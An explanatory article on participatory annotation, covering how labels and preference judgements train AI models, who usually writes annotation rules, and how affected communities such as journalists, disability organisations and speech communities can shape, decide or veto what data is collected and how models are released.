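# Participatory annotation: how affected communities choose, label and supervise AI training data

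## How human judgements become training data, and who usually decides

Data annotation means attaching human judgements to text, images, sound or video so that a machine-learning system can learn from the material or its developers can test the system against it. In most projects, a developer writes the rules and paid workers apply them. In participatory annotation, the people an AI system affects also help to shape the categories, the instructions or the choice of data.

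The affected community includes a system's users, anyone the system describes and anyone its outputs affect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a language model that helps a physician take clinical notes. The patient never uses the software but has a stake in what it writes.

### From one judgement to a model's behaviour

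Suppose a stranger who dislikes a journalist's articles sends her the message "Your daughter's school looks lovely." It contains no slur and no explicit threat. A social media platform that wants software to detect abuse hires data workers, people paid to collect, write, label or rate data for AI systems. One of them reads the message and gives it a label, either "abusive" or "not abusive". The developers use many thousands of labelled messages to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into fixed categories. For each message, the training procedure compares the program's prediction with the worker's label and adjusts the program to bring its predictions closer to the labels. When a similar message arrives a year later, whether the classifier flags it depends largely on what the workers chose.

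A chatbot needs other kinds of judgement. It is built on a large language model (LLM), which developers first train to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. Suppose the journalist pastes the message into a chatbot and asks whether she should worry. A data worker can write a good answer, saying that the message may be a veiled threat and that she should keep a copy and tell the school. Developers then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of such examples until its own answers resemble them.

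Comparing answers is usually quicker than writing them, so the developers have the model produce two. One tells the journalist that the message is probably harmless and suggests blocking the sender; the other treats it as a possible threat. The worker prefers the cautious answer. The question, the two answers and the worker's choice form a preference pair. Developers use a large collection of pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six LLM projects in *Decoding Alignment* and found that the early ones used this method. Several later projects train the chatbot directly on the pairs. With either method, the pair does not record why the worker preferred the cautious answer. It may have been because the answer was right about the danger, or only because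 it was kinder.

A rubric states the reasons for a judgement as a list of criteria, often with weights. An answer might earn three points for recognising the possible threat, two for advice to keep evidence, and one for not blaming the journalist. The points a rater awards add up to a rubric score, which developers can use as a test result or as a training signal. Developers can also give the rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. An LLM judge can score far more answers than any team of raters could read, which gives whoever wrote the criteria more influence.

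All of these judgements depend on a definition somebody wrote beforehand. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that annotation is a form of measurement, and that agreement among annotators does not prove they measured the right thing, since they may all be following the same flawed instruction. If the platform's instructions define abuse as insulting language, every careful worker will label the message about the school "not abusive", and the classifier will miss the threat even though the workers agreed perfectly.

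### Who decides by default

Annotators rarely write the annotation guide, which contains the categories, definitions and examples they apply. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two image annotation companies and found that people above the workers "vertically imposed" classifications on them. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes a common case in which annotation companies give workers a preset list of races, such as "White", "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Ambiguous", and tell them to assign people in photographs to it. Several workers may label the same image, but only one label is kept, and workers who think the list itself is wrong have no option for recording that.

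The best-documented example in language models is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, they scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality, completed a checklist for each answer (including whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class) and ranked the answers from best to worst. The contractors had real discretion, but OpenAI had chosen them partly because their ratings agreed with those of its own researchers. It told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The documentation describes training the reward model on the rankings but doesn't mention using the checklist answers for this. The researchers acknowledged that the model would pick up "our preferences, as the researchers designing this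 study" and, by proxy, OpenAI's.

Anthropic gave its workers more freedom in the early work behind its Claude models, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, in the hope that a varied group would give varied judgements. But the workers had no control over how the company used their answers. Anthropic picked the goals, collected data for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, adjusted the balance between them afterwards and threw out the comparisons in which workers had expressed only the weakest preference.

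Both cases date from 2022, and the companies have published much less since. Chalkidis found that most recent documentation does not mention whether or how developers use human judgements, while models generate a growing share of the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot say precisely what data workers on current leading models are allowed to decide.

The companies' written rules are easier to inspect. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains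 its models to respect them. Developers who build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever room remains. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Such a firm limit is a hard limit, a rule that disqualifies an output whatever its other merits.

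The journalist can get a blunter answer about the message by asking for one, but neither she nor the worker who rates the answers can lift a hard limit. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of top-level instructions. However, one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, moved from the top level to a level that users can override. OpenAI therefore decides both what the limits are and which ones users cannot override.

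Outsiders can influence OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, but they have no vote or veto. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the process behind the previous version, explains that any employee may propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. It credits public feedback with many past revisions, and OpenAI has invited readers to object to the new version too. The company also has a good argument for writing the rules down. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, people would have no text to dispute and the model would settle the hard cases. However, the text doesn't perfectly describe how the models behave, since OpenAI concedes that they do not yet fully reflect it.

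### The decisions inside "annotation"

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, and found that annotation involves a long series of decisions besides the choice of a label. Teams treat many of these decisions as defaults and never document them. Nine of the ten interviewees had managed annotation projects, so the interviews mostly reflect managers' views. One interviewee had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where a choice that looked like formatting changed what the data could show. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so the team had to decide whether to code each sentence or each whole exchange. It chose whole exchanges because annotators would agree more often. As a result, a claim about a woman's sexual wishes that was repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition may well be what sways a listener.

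The table sets out six of these decisions for the platform that wants to catch abusive messages.

| Decision | What it settles in the example | Who usually decides | Control of ordinary annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Which messages go into the dataset, and in which languages | Developer or client | Usually none |
| Defining categories | Whether a veiled threat counts as abuse | Developer or client, in the annotation guide | Little; sometimes they can comment on the guide |
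| Designing the interface | Whether workers see one message or the whole exchange, and whether they can answer "unsure" | Developer or annotation company | Usually none |
| Labelling | Whether this message fits a category | Annotators | Yes, within the guide |
| Settling disputes | Which label stands when workers disagree | Project manager, often by majority | Little; some projects let annotators confer |
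| Deciding later uses | Whether the labels train a filter, test a chatbot or go to another company | Developer or client | None |

There are exceptions. In Anthropic's early work, annotators wrote the prompts themselves, which gave them considerable influence over the data, and OpenAI revised its InstructGPT guide in response to feedback during the project. Still, annotators reliably control only the label, and the other decisions limit what a label can express. The table also leaves out an earlier decision, whether anyone should build the system at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) begins its list of decision points with that question.

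### Participatory annotation and community co-supervision

Annotation becomes participatory when affected people gain influence over some of the decisions that shape the labels. Tattle, a civic-technology organisation in India, builds datasets on online abuse in this way. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed it for eight months. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* describes how social workers, activists, journalists and others with experience of the abuse added and annotated examples and shaped the definitions of harm. In a project to test the safety of language models in Hindi, Tattle chose hate as the first subject, and the group jointly chose sex-related crimes as the second. It was still undecided which rights the contributors should hold over the finished datasets.

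Community co-supervision goes further by giving an affected community a shared right to decide how its judgements guide a model's training, testing and correction. The phrase is not an established technical term, so a project that uses it should specify the community's decision rights, meaning its powers to advise on, decide or veto particular steps. For example, a group of journalists does participatory annotation when it rewrites the platform's guide so that veiled threats count as abuse, and then labels messages with it. The group also shares in supervising the model if it can hold back a classifier that misses too many of those threats.

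Ordinary crowdsourcing can resemble participatory annotation because it may also involve a large and varied group of people, but its workers label separately and follow instructions they did not write. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, contrast this isolated labour with their own workshops, where journalists and activists discussed news reports of gender-related violence as they annotated them. Hiring people with relevant experience is not enough to make annotation participatory. If a platform hired a thousand women journalists to label abuse but none of them could change the instructions, the work would still be crowdsourcing.

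Participatory annotation produces judgements about particular messages and answers, while opinion polls about AI produce general views that somebody else has to turn into categories and examples before a model can learn from them. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, describes forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which thousands of people from around the world discussed AI and gave their opinions on questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. A poll of this kind can reach a representative sample, which a workshop of twenty people cannot, but Young points out that a general sample can dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake.

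### Origins

Participatory methods are older than their use in AI. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers to influence factory conditions. Participatory action research took shape earlier, in several countries, according to Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023). Action researchers let affected communities identify the problem, worked on it with them and tried to build up local power to decide. The two methods have since diverged. In Young's account, action research still tries to give decision-making power to the people a project affects, and it relies on long partnerships that are hard to reproduce at the scale of commercial AI. Participatory design has shifted towards improving products for their users. That suits technology companies better, but it tends to leave out affected people who aren't users, and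 it gives participants few chances to question the product's purpose.

Gao and colleagues name participatory design and action research as sources of participatory AI, and they based the format of their workshops partly on Latin American feminist organising. Researchers also inherited from these older traditions a warning about token participation, in which people are consulted but nothing changes. By 2023 the research institute Data & Society was describing a "participatory turn" in AI that included citizens' juries and the joint design of datasets. One of its examples was the Invisible Institute, where community-driven labelling turned badly organised records of police violence into a resource for holding institutions to account. Large developers have been slower to adopt these methods. In 2025 Chalkidis found research on letting the public help define a model's objectives, but no mainstream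 LLM project that had put it into practice.

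## Choosing who takes part and what they may decide

No platform can consult everyone its abuse classifier will affect, so someone has to choose who takes part, and it is nearly always the project's leaders. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems. In 74 of them the project leads picked the participants, and in 47 the leads relied on assumptions about a person's or group's background. One industry researcher described the method as "just talk to some of your friends".

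### Whom to invite

The message about the school the journalist's daughter attends concerns at least five groups. The platform's users send and receive such messages. The data also describes people who may have no account, such as the daughter. Women journalists are among those most exposed to harm. Moderators have to review whatever the classifier flags, and the general public has an interest in what people can safely say online.

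Users are usually the easiest to find, and they can tell developers whether a system does its job. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 "participation brokers", people who bring participants into machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something developers can use. The brokers typically put intended users first, such as the medical professionals who would work with a diagnostic tool. Patients were much harder to include. One broker said, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development," and argued that innovation "is not a consensus-building process".

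The people in the data have a different claim, because they supply the material and may suffer from the mistakes without having agreed to either. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) give the example of Reddit, where moderators made more than 8,000 forums private to protest against the company's data deals with AI firms. They argue that people first need enough information to make a decision, and then a real chance to refuse, before they can have meaningful power over the outcome. Broad terms of service do not amount to consent in this sense.

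Young argues for starting with the people most likely to be harmed because of their identity, profession or economic position. They are closest to the risks, so their input leads to specific changes, which Young expects to protect everyone else too. For example, a journalist who has been stalked can explain why a compliment about a school is frightening, which a random sample of users might well miss.

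But a classifier designed only around the targets of abuse may delete too much, which hurts people whose harmless messages disappear and activists who quote threats to expose them. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue on democratic grounds that decisions affecting the public should include input from everyone they affect. Young accepts that the most affected people do not represent "all" people; Young's argument is about whom to ask first. That argument is strongest when participants are finding failures and defining categories. It is weaker when they have to settle a trade-off, such as how many harmless messages the platform may delete to catch one more threat, because other people bear some of the harm.

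Frontline workers see more cases than any one affected person, and they know what happens after the software produces a result. Some of Cooper and Zafiroglu's brokers, working in the Global South, sought out local experts who were struggling with systems built elsewhere. One broker called the effort of making such systems work an under-recognised form of participation. But workers also have their own interests. A moderator with a daily quota, for example, may prefer categories that are quick to apply, even if they are less accurate.

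The argument for involving the general public is legitimacy. Organisers draw a random sample that resembles the population and ask its members to deliberate. This suits rules that will bind everybody, such as a hard limit. Young notes that the results tend to be abstract, so a public assembly is unlikely to settle whether the message about the school is a threat.

Practical obstacles often determine who takes part. A social-welfare researcher told Delgado and colleagues that the children their system affected had no say because the law does not let children make decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) describes another researcher who left out a group because ethics approval and other paperwork could have added years to the project. That researcher later regretted it and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

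### How to find participants

Kim and colleagues examined recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers about their experience of recruiting participants. Most recruitment went through organisations, but a project can also approach individuals directly or invite an existing network.

Recruiting individuals gives organisers the most control over the mix of participants. For their study, Ajmani and colleagues circulated a call in researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, screened the replies with a survey and chose three people from each of four roles. An open call can start quickly and reach people whom no organisation speaks for. However, those who answer tend to have time and interest, and people who don't know a developer have little reason to trust it with accounts of painful experiences. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that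 an unexpected offer of paid participation can look "like weird marketing research".

A civil-society organisation that people already trust, such as a press-freedom charity, can help a project gain their trust. Its staff also know how to reach people and what support they need. Working with a charity takes longer because it has limited staff and its own priorities. One researcher's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations. Personal contacts worked better, but another interviewee warned that researchers who stay "too close to home" keep hearing from people with the same interests.

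Members of an existing network, such as a group of women reporters who already meet, know each other and can push back together. Some of Cooper and Zafiroglu's brokers therefore chose established groups over new ones to even out the balance of power. If the developer already has a good relationship with the network, work can begin soon; if not, building that relationship may take longer than an open call. The network also represents only its members, so freelancers who never joined and reporters whom abuse has driven out of the profession will be missing.

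Kim and colleagues did not test these routes against each other, and they interviewed researchers, not community groups. The comparison therefore rests on organisers' experience and some inference. A project can combine the routes: a network leads the writing of the annotation guide, and unaffiliated people are then recruited to look for what the network missed.

### When one person speaks for a community

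Many projects save time by using stand-ins for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues describe researchers who relied on policymakers to "somehow summarize whatever the affected users are saying", a project in which educators played the part of children, and another that used actors trained to play patients. Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, argue that community leaders and other proxies have valuable insights but cannot fully speak for other people's experiences and needs.

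The problem gets worse when members of the community disagree. Suppose the chair of the reporters' network tells the platform that women journalists want veiled threats deleted automatically. Some members want to keep the messages as evidence for the police, and others worry about losing contact with sources whose messages are deleted by mistake. If the platform hears only from the chair, it will record a consensus that doesn't exist and write an annotation guide that treats one faction's view as the correct label. Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting members known to disagree and by asking any spokesperson to report objections along with the majority view.

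Some developers train a model on people's choices and use it to represent those people. In one resource-allocation project that Delgado and colleagues studied, participants compared pairs of options to train such a model, and many had changed their priorities by the end. The project's researcher felt that modelling their values was like "trying to hit a moving target".

### Advising, deciding and vetoing

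Delgado and colleagues place participation on a scale with four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. If the platform consults the journalists, it asks them to rank options it has already written. If it includes them, they also discuss those options. If it collaborates with them, they help draft the options. If they own the process, they decide both the outcome and how to reach it. The scale builds on Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control. Arnstein classed informing and consultation as tokenism.

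Most of the 80 projects were consultative. All let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let participants shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight let participants give input on the model itself, for example on which features it used or how certain it had to be before it flagged something. None let participants rule out AI. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 engaged with participants only once.

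Stating the community's rights at each step is clearer than giving the whole project a single label, because people may have real power over the categories and none over the release. A right to advise lets the community give its opinion, but the developer chooses. A right to decide makes the community's choice binding. A veto lets the community block a choice but not pick the replacement. The table applies these rights to the abuse classifier, with the reporters' network as the community.

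| Step | Advise | Decide | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The network comments on the proposed sources and languages | The network selects them within an agreed budget | The network can exclude a source, such as private messages |
| Categories | It suggests changes to the annotation guide | It writes and approves the definition of a veiled threat | It can reject a definition before labelling starts |
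| Output rules | It comments on which messages the platform should hide, flag or leave alone | It sets those rules within the law | It can block a rule, such as automatic deletion of quoted threats |
| Release | It reports whether it thinks the classifier is ready | It judges whether the classifier has passed the agreed tests | It can hold back a classifier that misses too many threats |
| Withdrawal | It reports harm and recommends a pause | It orders a pause and sets the conditions for ending it | It can stop the platform from switching a paused classifier back on |

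A project can choose a different column for each row, but the rights depend on each other. If the network decides the categories and the platform alone sets the output rules, the platform can accept the network's definition of a veiled threat and then do nothing about messages that meet it. A veto over release is little use unless the network sees the test results and has time to study them. Vetoes also give a small group power over people who never chose that group, which is a good reason to limit vetoes to harms the group would bear. Mushkani and colleagues accept that technical oversight or legal accountability may restrict what participants can decide in healthcare and criminal justice.

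Participants rarely have the power to withdraw an AI system. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), many initiatives involve people briefly, after someone else has set the objectives, and seldom give them rights to contest or audit a system once it is in use. To fill this gap, Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes "capability vouchers" that would let authorised community stewards restrict or pause a particular function, but only inside an organisation that had agreed to honour them. The proposal includes a basic check of its record format and a plan for evaluating it in future deployments, so there is no evidence yet that an organisation would obey a voucher when a pause was expensive.

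### What a written mandate should contain

Participants need to see the terms before they agree to take part. Mushkani's standard for recording participation covers people's roles (including those of any intermediaries), recruitment, consent and privacy, pay, and limits on keeping and reusing contributions. It also calls for linking each contribution to any change it caused, and that change to a test that developers can rerun. For example, if a journalist reports that the classifier missed the message about the school, the record would link her report to the revised guide and to a test message that every later version of the classifier must flag.

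Without such links, even a large contribution is hard to trace. Mushkani examined the documents of four urban-planning projects, including one in Montreal that had produced more than 42,000 annotations, and found that they described participation mainly in narrative form.

A record of what happened cannot settle a dispute about who was entitled to decide. For that, the mandate should also state:

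- which right the community holds at each step, and who may exercise it;
- what information participants will receive, and how long they have to respond;
- how the group reaches a decision when it is divided, and where it records dissent;
- when the developer must reply to advice, with reasons for anything it rejects;
- what happens to the labels if participants withdraw, or if the developer wants to use them for another product;
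- whether the rights continue when the developer replaces the model or sells the system, and who can enforce them.

Mushkani points out that a supplier can change a model after a public body has bought it, which may undo earlier commitments.

### Participation-washing

An organisation can also invite people mainly to make its decisions look legitimate, or to get work from them on poor terms. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unacknowledged participation, from crowdworkers who label images to web users who classify photographs to prove they are human. Much of it happens without consent or pay. They contrast this work, and token consultation, with what they call participation as justice, a long-term partnership that benefits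 everyone involved. Communities in such a partnership help decide whether a model should be built at all, according to the summary of their work in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024).

Annotation is especially open to the charge because labelling by affected people is both useful labour and good publicity. If the platform hired women journalists only as labellers and then advertised a filter "designed with women journalists", the claim would be false even if it paid them well.

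Language-model developers have faced similar criticism. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) looked at five efforts to gather wider input on how models should behave and judged all of them consultative. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped produce a set of principles for Anthropic's models. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of them in its later models.

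One researcher defended limited consultation, telling Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours but that this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues argue that this is not always true, because a token exercise can exploit participants, strengthen whoever already dominates a community or replace more meaningful participation. They want each project to specify how much authority participants will have, but do not insist that every project hand over ownership. Sloane and colleagues also accept short-term consultation where it is the most feasible option, provided the organisers design it for the setting.

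A platform might need only two hours with a few journalists to discover that the annotation guide overlooks veiled threats. It is being honest with them if it says beforehand that it will make the decision itself, tells them afterwards what it changed, and does not claim that they approved the classifier.

### How much influence projects document

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the broadest recent count, maps 131 projects. It includes only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions. User testing alone did not count. Mushkani classed 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as public consultation.

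| Stage | Projects with documented participation |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Many projects appear at more than one stage. The low figures for training and development fit what Cooper and Zafiroglu heard from brokers, who found model development the hardest stage to open to participants and had few dependable tools for it. Some also thought this stage mattered less. "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there," one said. That is only partly true of the abuse classifier. Developers may still choose the confidence score at which it flags a message, and a high enough threshold would let most veiled threats through, whatever the journalists had written in the guide.

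The map is not a complete count of projects. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. The evidence also varies, and Mushkani marked 61 entries as needing caution or further review.

Above all, the counts do not measure how much influence participants had. A project appears under problem formulation if its documents show participation at that stage, whether participants made the decision or only influenced someone else's. This also makes it risky to infer progress from the counts. In Delgado and colleagues' 2023 review, a tenth of the projects involved people in shaping scope and purpose, while almost two-thirds of Mushkani's projects document participation in formulating the problem. The difference may be due more to selection than to any change in practice, because Mushkani excluded projects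 with no documented way for participants to have influence.

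## Deciding what data is collected and what is left out

A model cannot learn from examples that nobody collected, however carefully annotators label the rest. If a platform collects only public posts, its classifier will not be trained on the threats that women journalists receive in private messages.

### The purpose of the dataset

The journalists' network first needs to know whether the platform will train its classifier on their messages or only test it with them. Training usually takes far more examples than testing. A test set can be small, but it has to stay out of the training data, since a model may do well on messages it was trained on. The network could keep the test messages on its own computers, run the classifier there and send the platform only the scores.

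World Wide Dishes is a small dataset of food and customs, made for testing. Its organisers, most of them machine-learning researchers with ties to African research networks, wanted to record food that web data covers badly. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a month-long campaign in April 2024 collected 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The dataset also has 372 images. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper was also an organiser, so they are describing their own project.

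*The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) then used dish names to test three image generators. Each model generated pictures of dishes from five African countries and the United States, and people from each country reviewed them. The table shows how often the reviewers saw the right dish.

| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 83% | 42% |
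| South Africa | 32% | 54% | 16% |
| Kenya | 23% | 39% | 16% |
| Cameroon | 19% | 15% | 3% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| Algeria | 5% | 29% | 10% |

When the models failed on an African dish, they tended to draw a generic soup or stew. They also put African food in rough clay bowls, whether or not the dish is served in one. Reviewers described 31.5% of the Nigerian pictures as disturbing, compared with 3.1% of the American ones. All three models are now old and some dishes may have had only one reviewer, so the figures are weak evidence about current generators. They still show that local reviewers can find errors that an outsider who has never seen the dish cannot recognize.

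Magomere and colleagues also compared the collection with World Cuisines, a dataset of 2,414 dishes taken from Wikipedia and Wikimedia. They could not find 462 of their dishes in it by name, although spelling differences may explain some of the gaps. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries. In Nigeria, pottage is a category of dishes, and contributors had entered three distinct ones.

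A dataset's purpose also affects how much contributors have to reveal. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) considers recordings of queer speakers. Spoken commands might be enough to test a voice assistant, but testing whether software wrongly treats queer speech as toxic would take real conversation, which can include intimate details that somebody later has to remove.

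They propose that the community make such choices itself by working through four groups of questions:

- whom the project serves, and who is missing;
- what kind of speech it needs, how to store it and who may use it;
- how people can take part and receive credit;
- which choices belong to the group and which to each person.

Later answers can require the group to revisit earlier ones. For example, if the group decides to record only English, it also changes who the community is. The framework is a proposal, and its authors have not yet built a dataset with it.

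### What counts as a good example

Disabled people might reject even an accurate picture of a disabled person. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of what a good picture would look like. Microsoft researchers ran the study with three paid partner organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. A project lead from each organisation worked on it three days a week.

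Abstract questions had produced vague answers about "independence" or "diversity", so the leads began with photographs. Each chose 10 to 12 pictures and explained what made them good. They then arranged their main themes as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages, and discussed the themes with members. The vision-impairment organisation held a workshop for 16 people and the short-stature organisation consulted 57. The American organisation consulted only board members and committee chairs.

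All three leads chose work as a theme but meant different things by it. The American lead wanted to show people with dwarfism doing everyday jobs, while the short-stature lead wanted to include leaders, such as a politician. The vision-impairment lead included a blind DJ. His rule for pictures of assistive technology was that the person's hands should be on the device.

Members didn't always agree on what to include. At the vision-impairment workshop, people from Nairobi worried that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that omitting these scenes would ignore rural members. The lead decided to consult the rural members. He had assumed that visually impaired people did not farm, but through these consultations he met many who did, and he added farming as a category.

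The researchers then turned the themes into data requirements, asking each organisation to collect 400 photographs, ideally about 20 for each of four sub-themes under five themes. The even numbers were meant to stop one subject from dominating a model trained on the pictures. These targets did not suit the communities well. The short-stature lead wanted to reflect 42 tribes, and the American lead had some 400 types of dwarfism to consider. The researchers relaxed the targets, and the vision-impairment library ended up with 13 pictures of farming and seven of the digital economy.

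For every photograph, the lead wrote why it was a good representation and marked up to five people, animals or objects that mattered. Each lead used their own organisation's terms, "people of short stature" in one case and "people with dwarfism" in another. A language model turned each explanation into a prompt, image generators made pictures from some of the prompts, and each lead rated about 300 of the results from 1 to 5. One picture showed a teacher on a stepping stool, so it would have passed a check for whether it contained a stool. The short-stature lead rated it "bad", partly because the stool looked easy to fall from. Her members use stools that fold and have a second step.

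All three organisations said they were very satisfied with how their libraries represented them. But no model was trained on the libraries in the study, so it cannot show that they improve one. Four hundred pictures might help to adjust or test an existing image generator, but they are far too few to build one.

World Wide Dishes set no such standard. Contributors described food from their own lives, and the organisers did not rule on which country a dish came from or whose version was authentic. This was reasonable for a record of what people eat, whereas the disability organisations had to be selective because they wanted to change how outsiders see their members.

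### Who contributes

World Wide Dishes collected data through a published form, but it depended on "community ambassadors", people with close ties to a region, to recruit contributors, help them with the form and pass their complaints to the organisers. One ambassador posted repeatedly on social media with little result, then wrote to people individually.

Contributors and ambassadors also changed what the project collected and how. In focus groups before the campaign, they suggested fields the organisers would not have known to include, such as the time of day people eat a dish and the utensils they use. Ambassadors asked for a website that worked on phones with slow connections, and 62% of contributors used a mobile device. The ambassadors also pointed out that contributors could translate the university's consent form but not understand it, so the organisers wrote a short version and linked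 to the full one. The organisers had planned to use mailing lists but set up WhatsApp groups at contributors' request.

Families worked together on many entries. Contributors phoned their mothers and grandmothers to ask about dishes they had grown up eating but could not explain. A platform that treats shared work on an entry as cheating, as some crowdsourcing companies treat shared accounts, would have lost this knowledge.

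The coverage was still uneven. The project's public leaderboard listed 103 dishes from 22 people for Nigeria, 85 from four people for Algeria and 33 from a single person for the Philippines. The Philippine entries all reflected one person's idea of the country's food, so the number of dishes alone would make the country seem better covered than it was.

The organisers paid nobody because they had no funds. Some ambassadors were therefore reluctant to ask friends and relatives to contribute, and Hall and colleagues worry that they exploited people's wish to see their culture represented. They also had to delete submissions of unclear origin, often because contributors had taken pictures from the web without a suitable licence. An open dataset requires such deletions, but they removed knowledge that the project was set up to preserve.

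### What should stay out of the data

The journalist may want the classifier to learn from the message about the school without giving the platform anything that identifies her daughter. The disability organisations had the same difficulty with photographs of groups and children. Members of the vision-impairment organisation agreed to leave out pictures with strangers and to ask relatives and other people they knew for consent. The organisation worked through schools to photograph children, with their guardians' approval. Adults in the American organisation contributed pictures of themselves as children, so no guardian had to decide for them.

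Labelling a recording sometimes puts the speaker at more risk than the recording itself. Speech datasets routinely include the speaker's gender, but for a non-binary speaker that label reveals membership of the queer community. Leaving it out protects the speaker but makes it impossible to check whether the system works for non-binary people, for whom evidence is already limited. Sheppard and colleagues describe a test of speech models on a public dataset with "male", "female" and "other" categories. None of the models did best for the "other" group, but that group had only 8 to 86 speakers, depending on the language, too few for a firm conclusion.

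A community may also want a system not to understand some of its speech, whether because of cultural rules about who may hear it, for privacy or to resist surveillance. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, call this "productive non-recognition". They argue that communities should decide when a system listens, what it stores and what it leaves unrecognised. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test how a product would do this.

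If a community keeps its ceremonies out of a speech dataset, a system that learned the language from other recordings may still transcribe a ceremony when someone brings a phone to it. Preventing this requires a rule in the product itself, such as switching off the microphone in agreed settings or deleting the audio without transcribing it. The developer controls that rule, so the community's refusal is secure only if its decision rights extend to the finished product.

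### The cost of being left out

The main objection to refusal is that it can leave people with a system that works badly for them. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this happens even when nobody formally decides to refuse. People who distrust a voice system stop using it, so its developers receive less of their speech and fewer corrections, and the system keeps making the mistakes that drove them away. Where a hospital or public office relies on voice software, those mistakes can delay or deny a service. The abuse classifier will have the same problem if the journalists keep every private threat to themselves, because it will learn mainly from public insults and go on missing the threats.

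This objection depends on people getting a better system in return for their data, which may not happen. The developer can ignore the data or use it for another product. The data may also not help, as in an experiment where fine-tuning on raw local consultations made a model worse. Even a system that recognizes people better can harm them. Some developers have claimed to build "gaydar" software that identifies queer people. If such software worked, more recordings of queer speakers would make it more harmful, and a community would have good reason to refuse to provide any.

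Other communities want their data to be public. StammerTalk, a project started by speech researchers who stutter, collected recordings from people in the Chinese-speaking stuttering community, who pressed for the dataset to be public. Sheppard and colleagues report that a later survey found taking part had contributed to feelings of empowerment, but that the core team had designed the project without the speakers. A rule that sensitive speech must always stay private would still have overridden this community's wishes.

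In most cases, it is better for a community to withhold some data than all of it. It can hold back ceremonies, names or identity labels and still provide everyday speech. It can also limit who has access. For example, Databrary, an archive that includes videos of children, accepts only researchers with ethics training whose institution has an ethics review board. A private test set reveals even less, but developers can use it only to learn that their system is failing, and they need other data to fix it.

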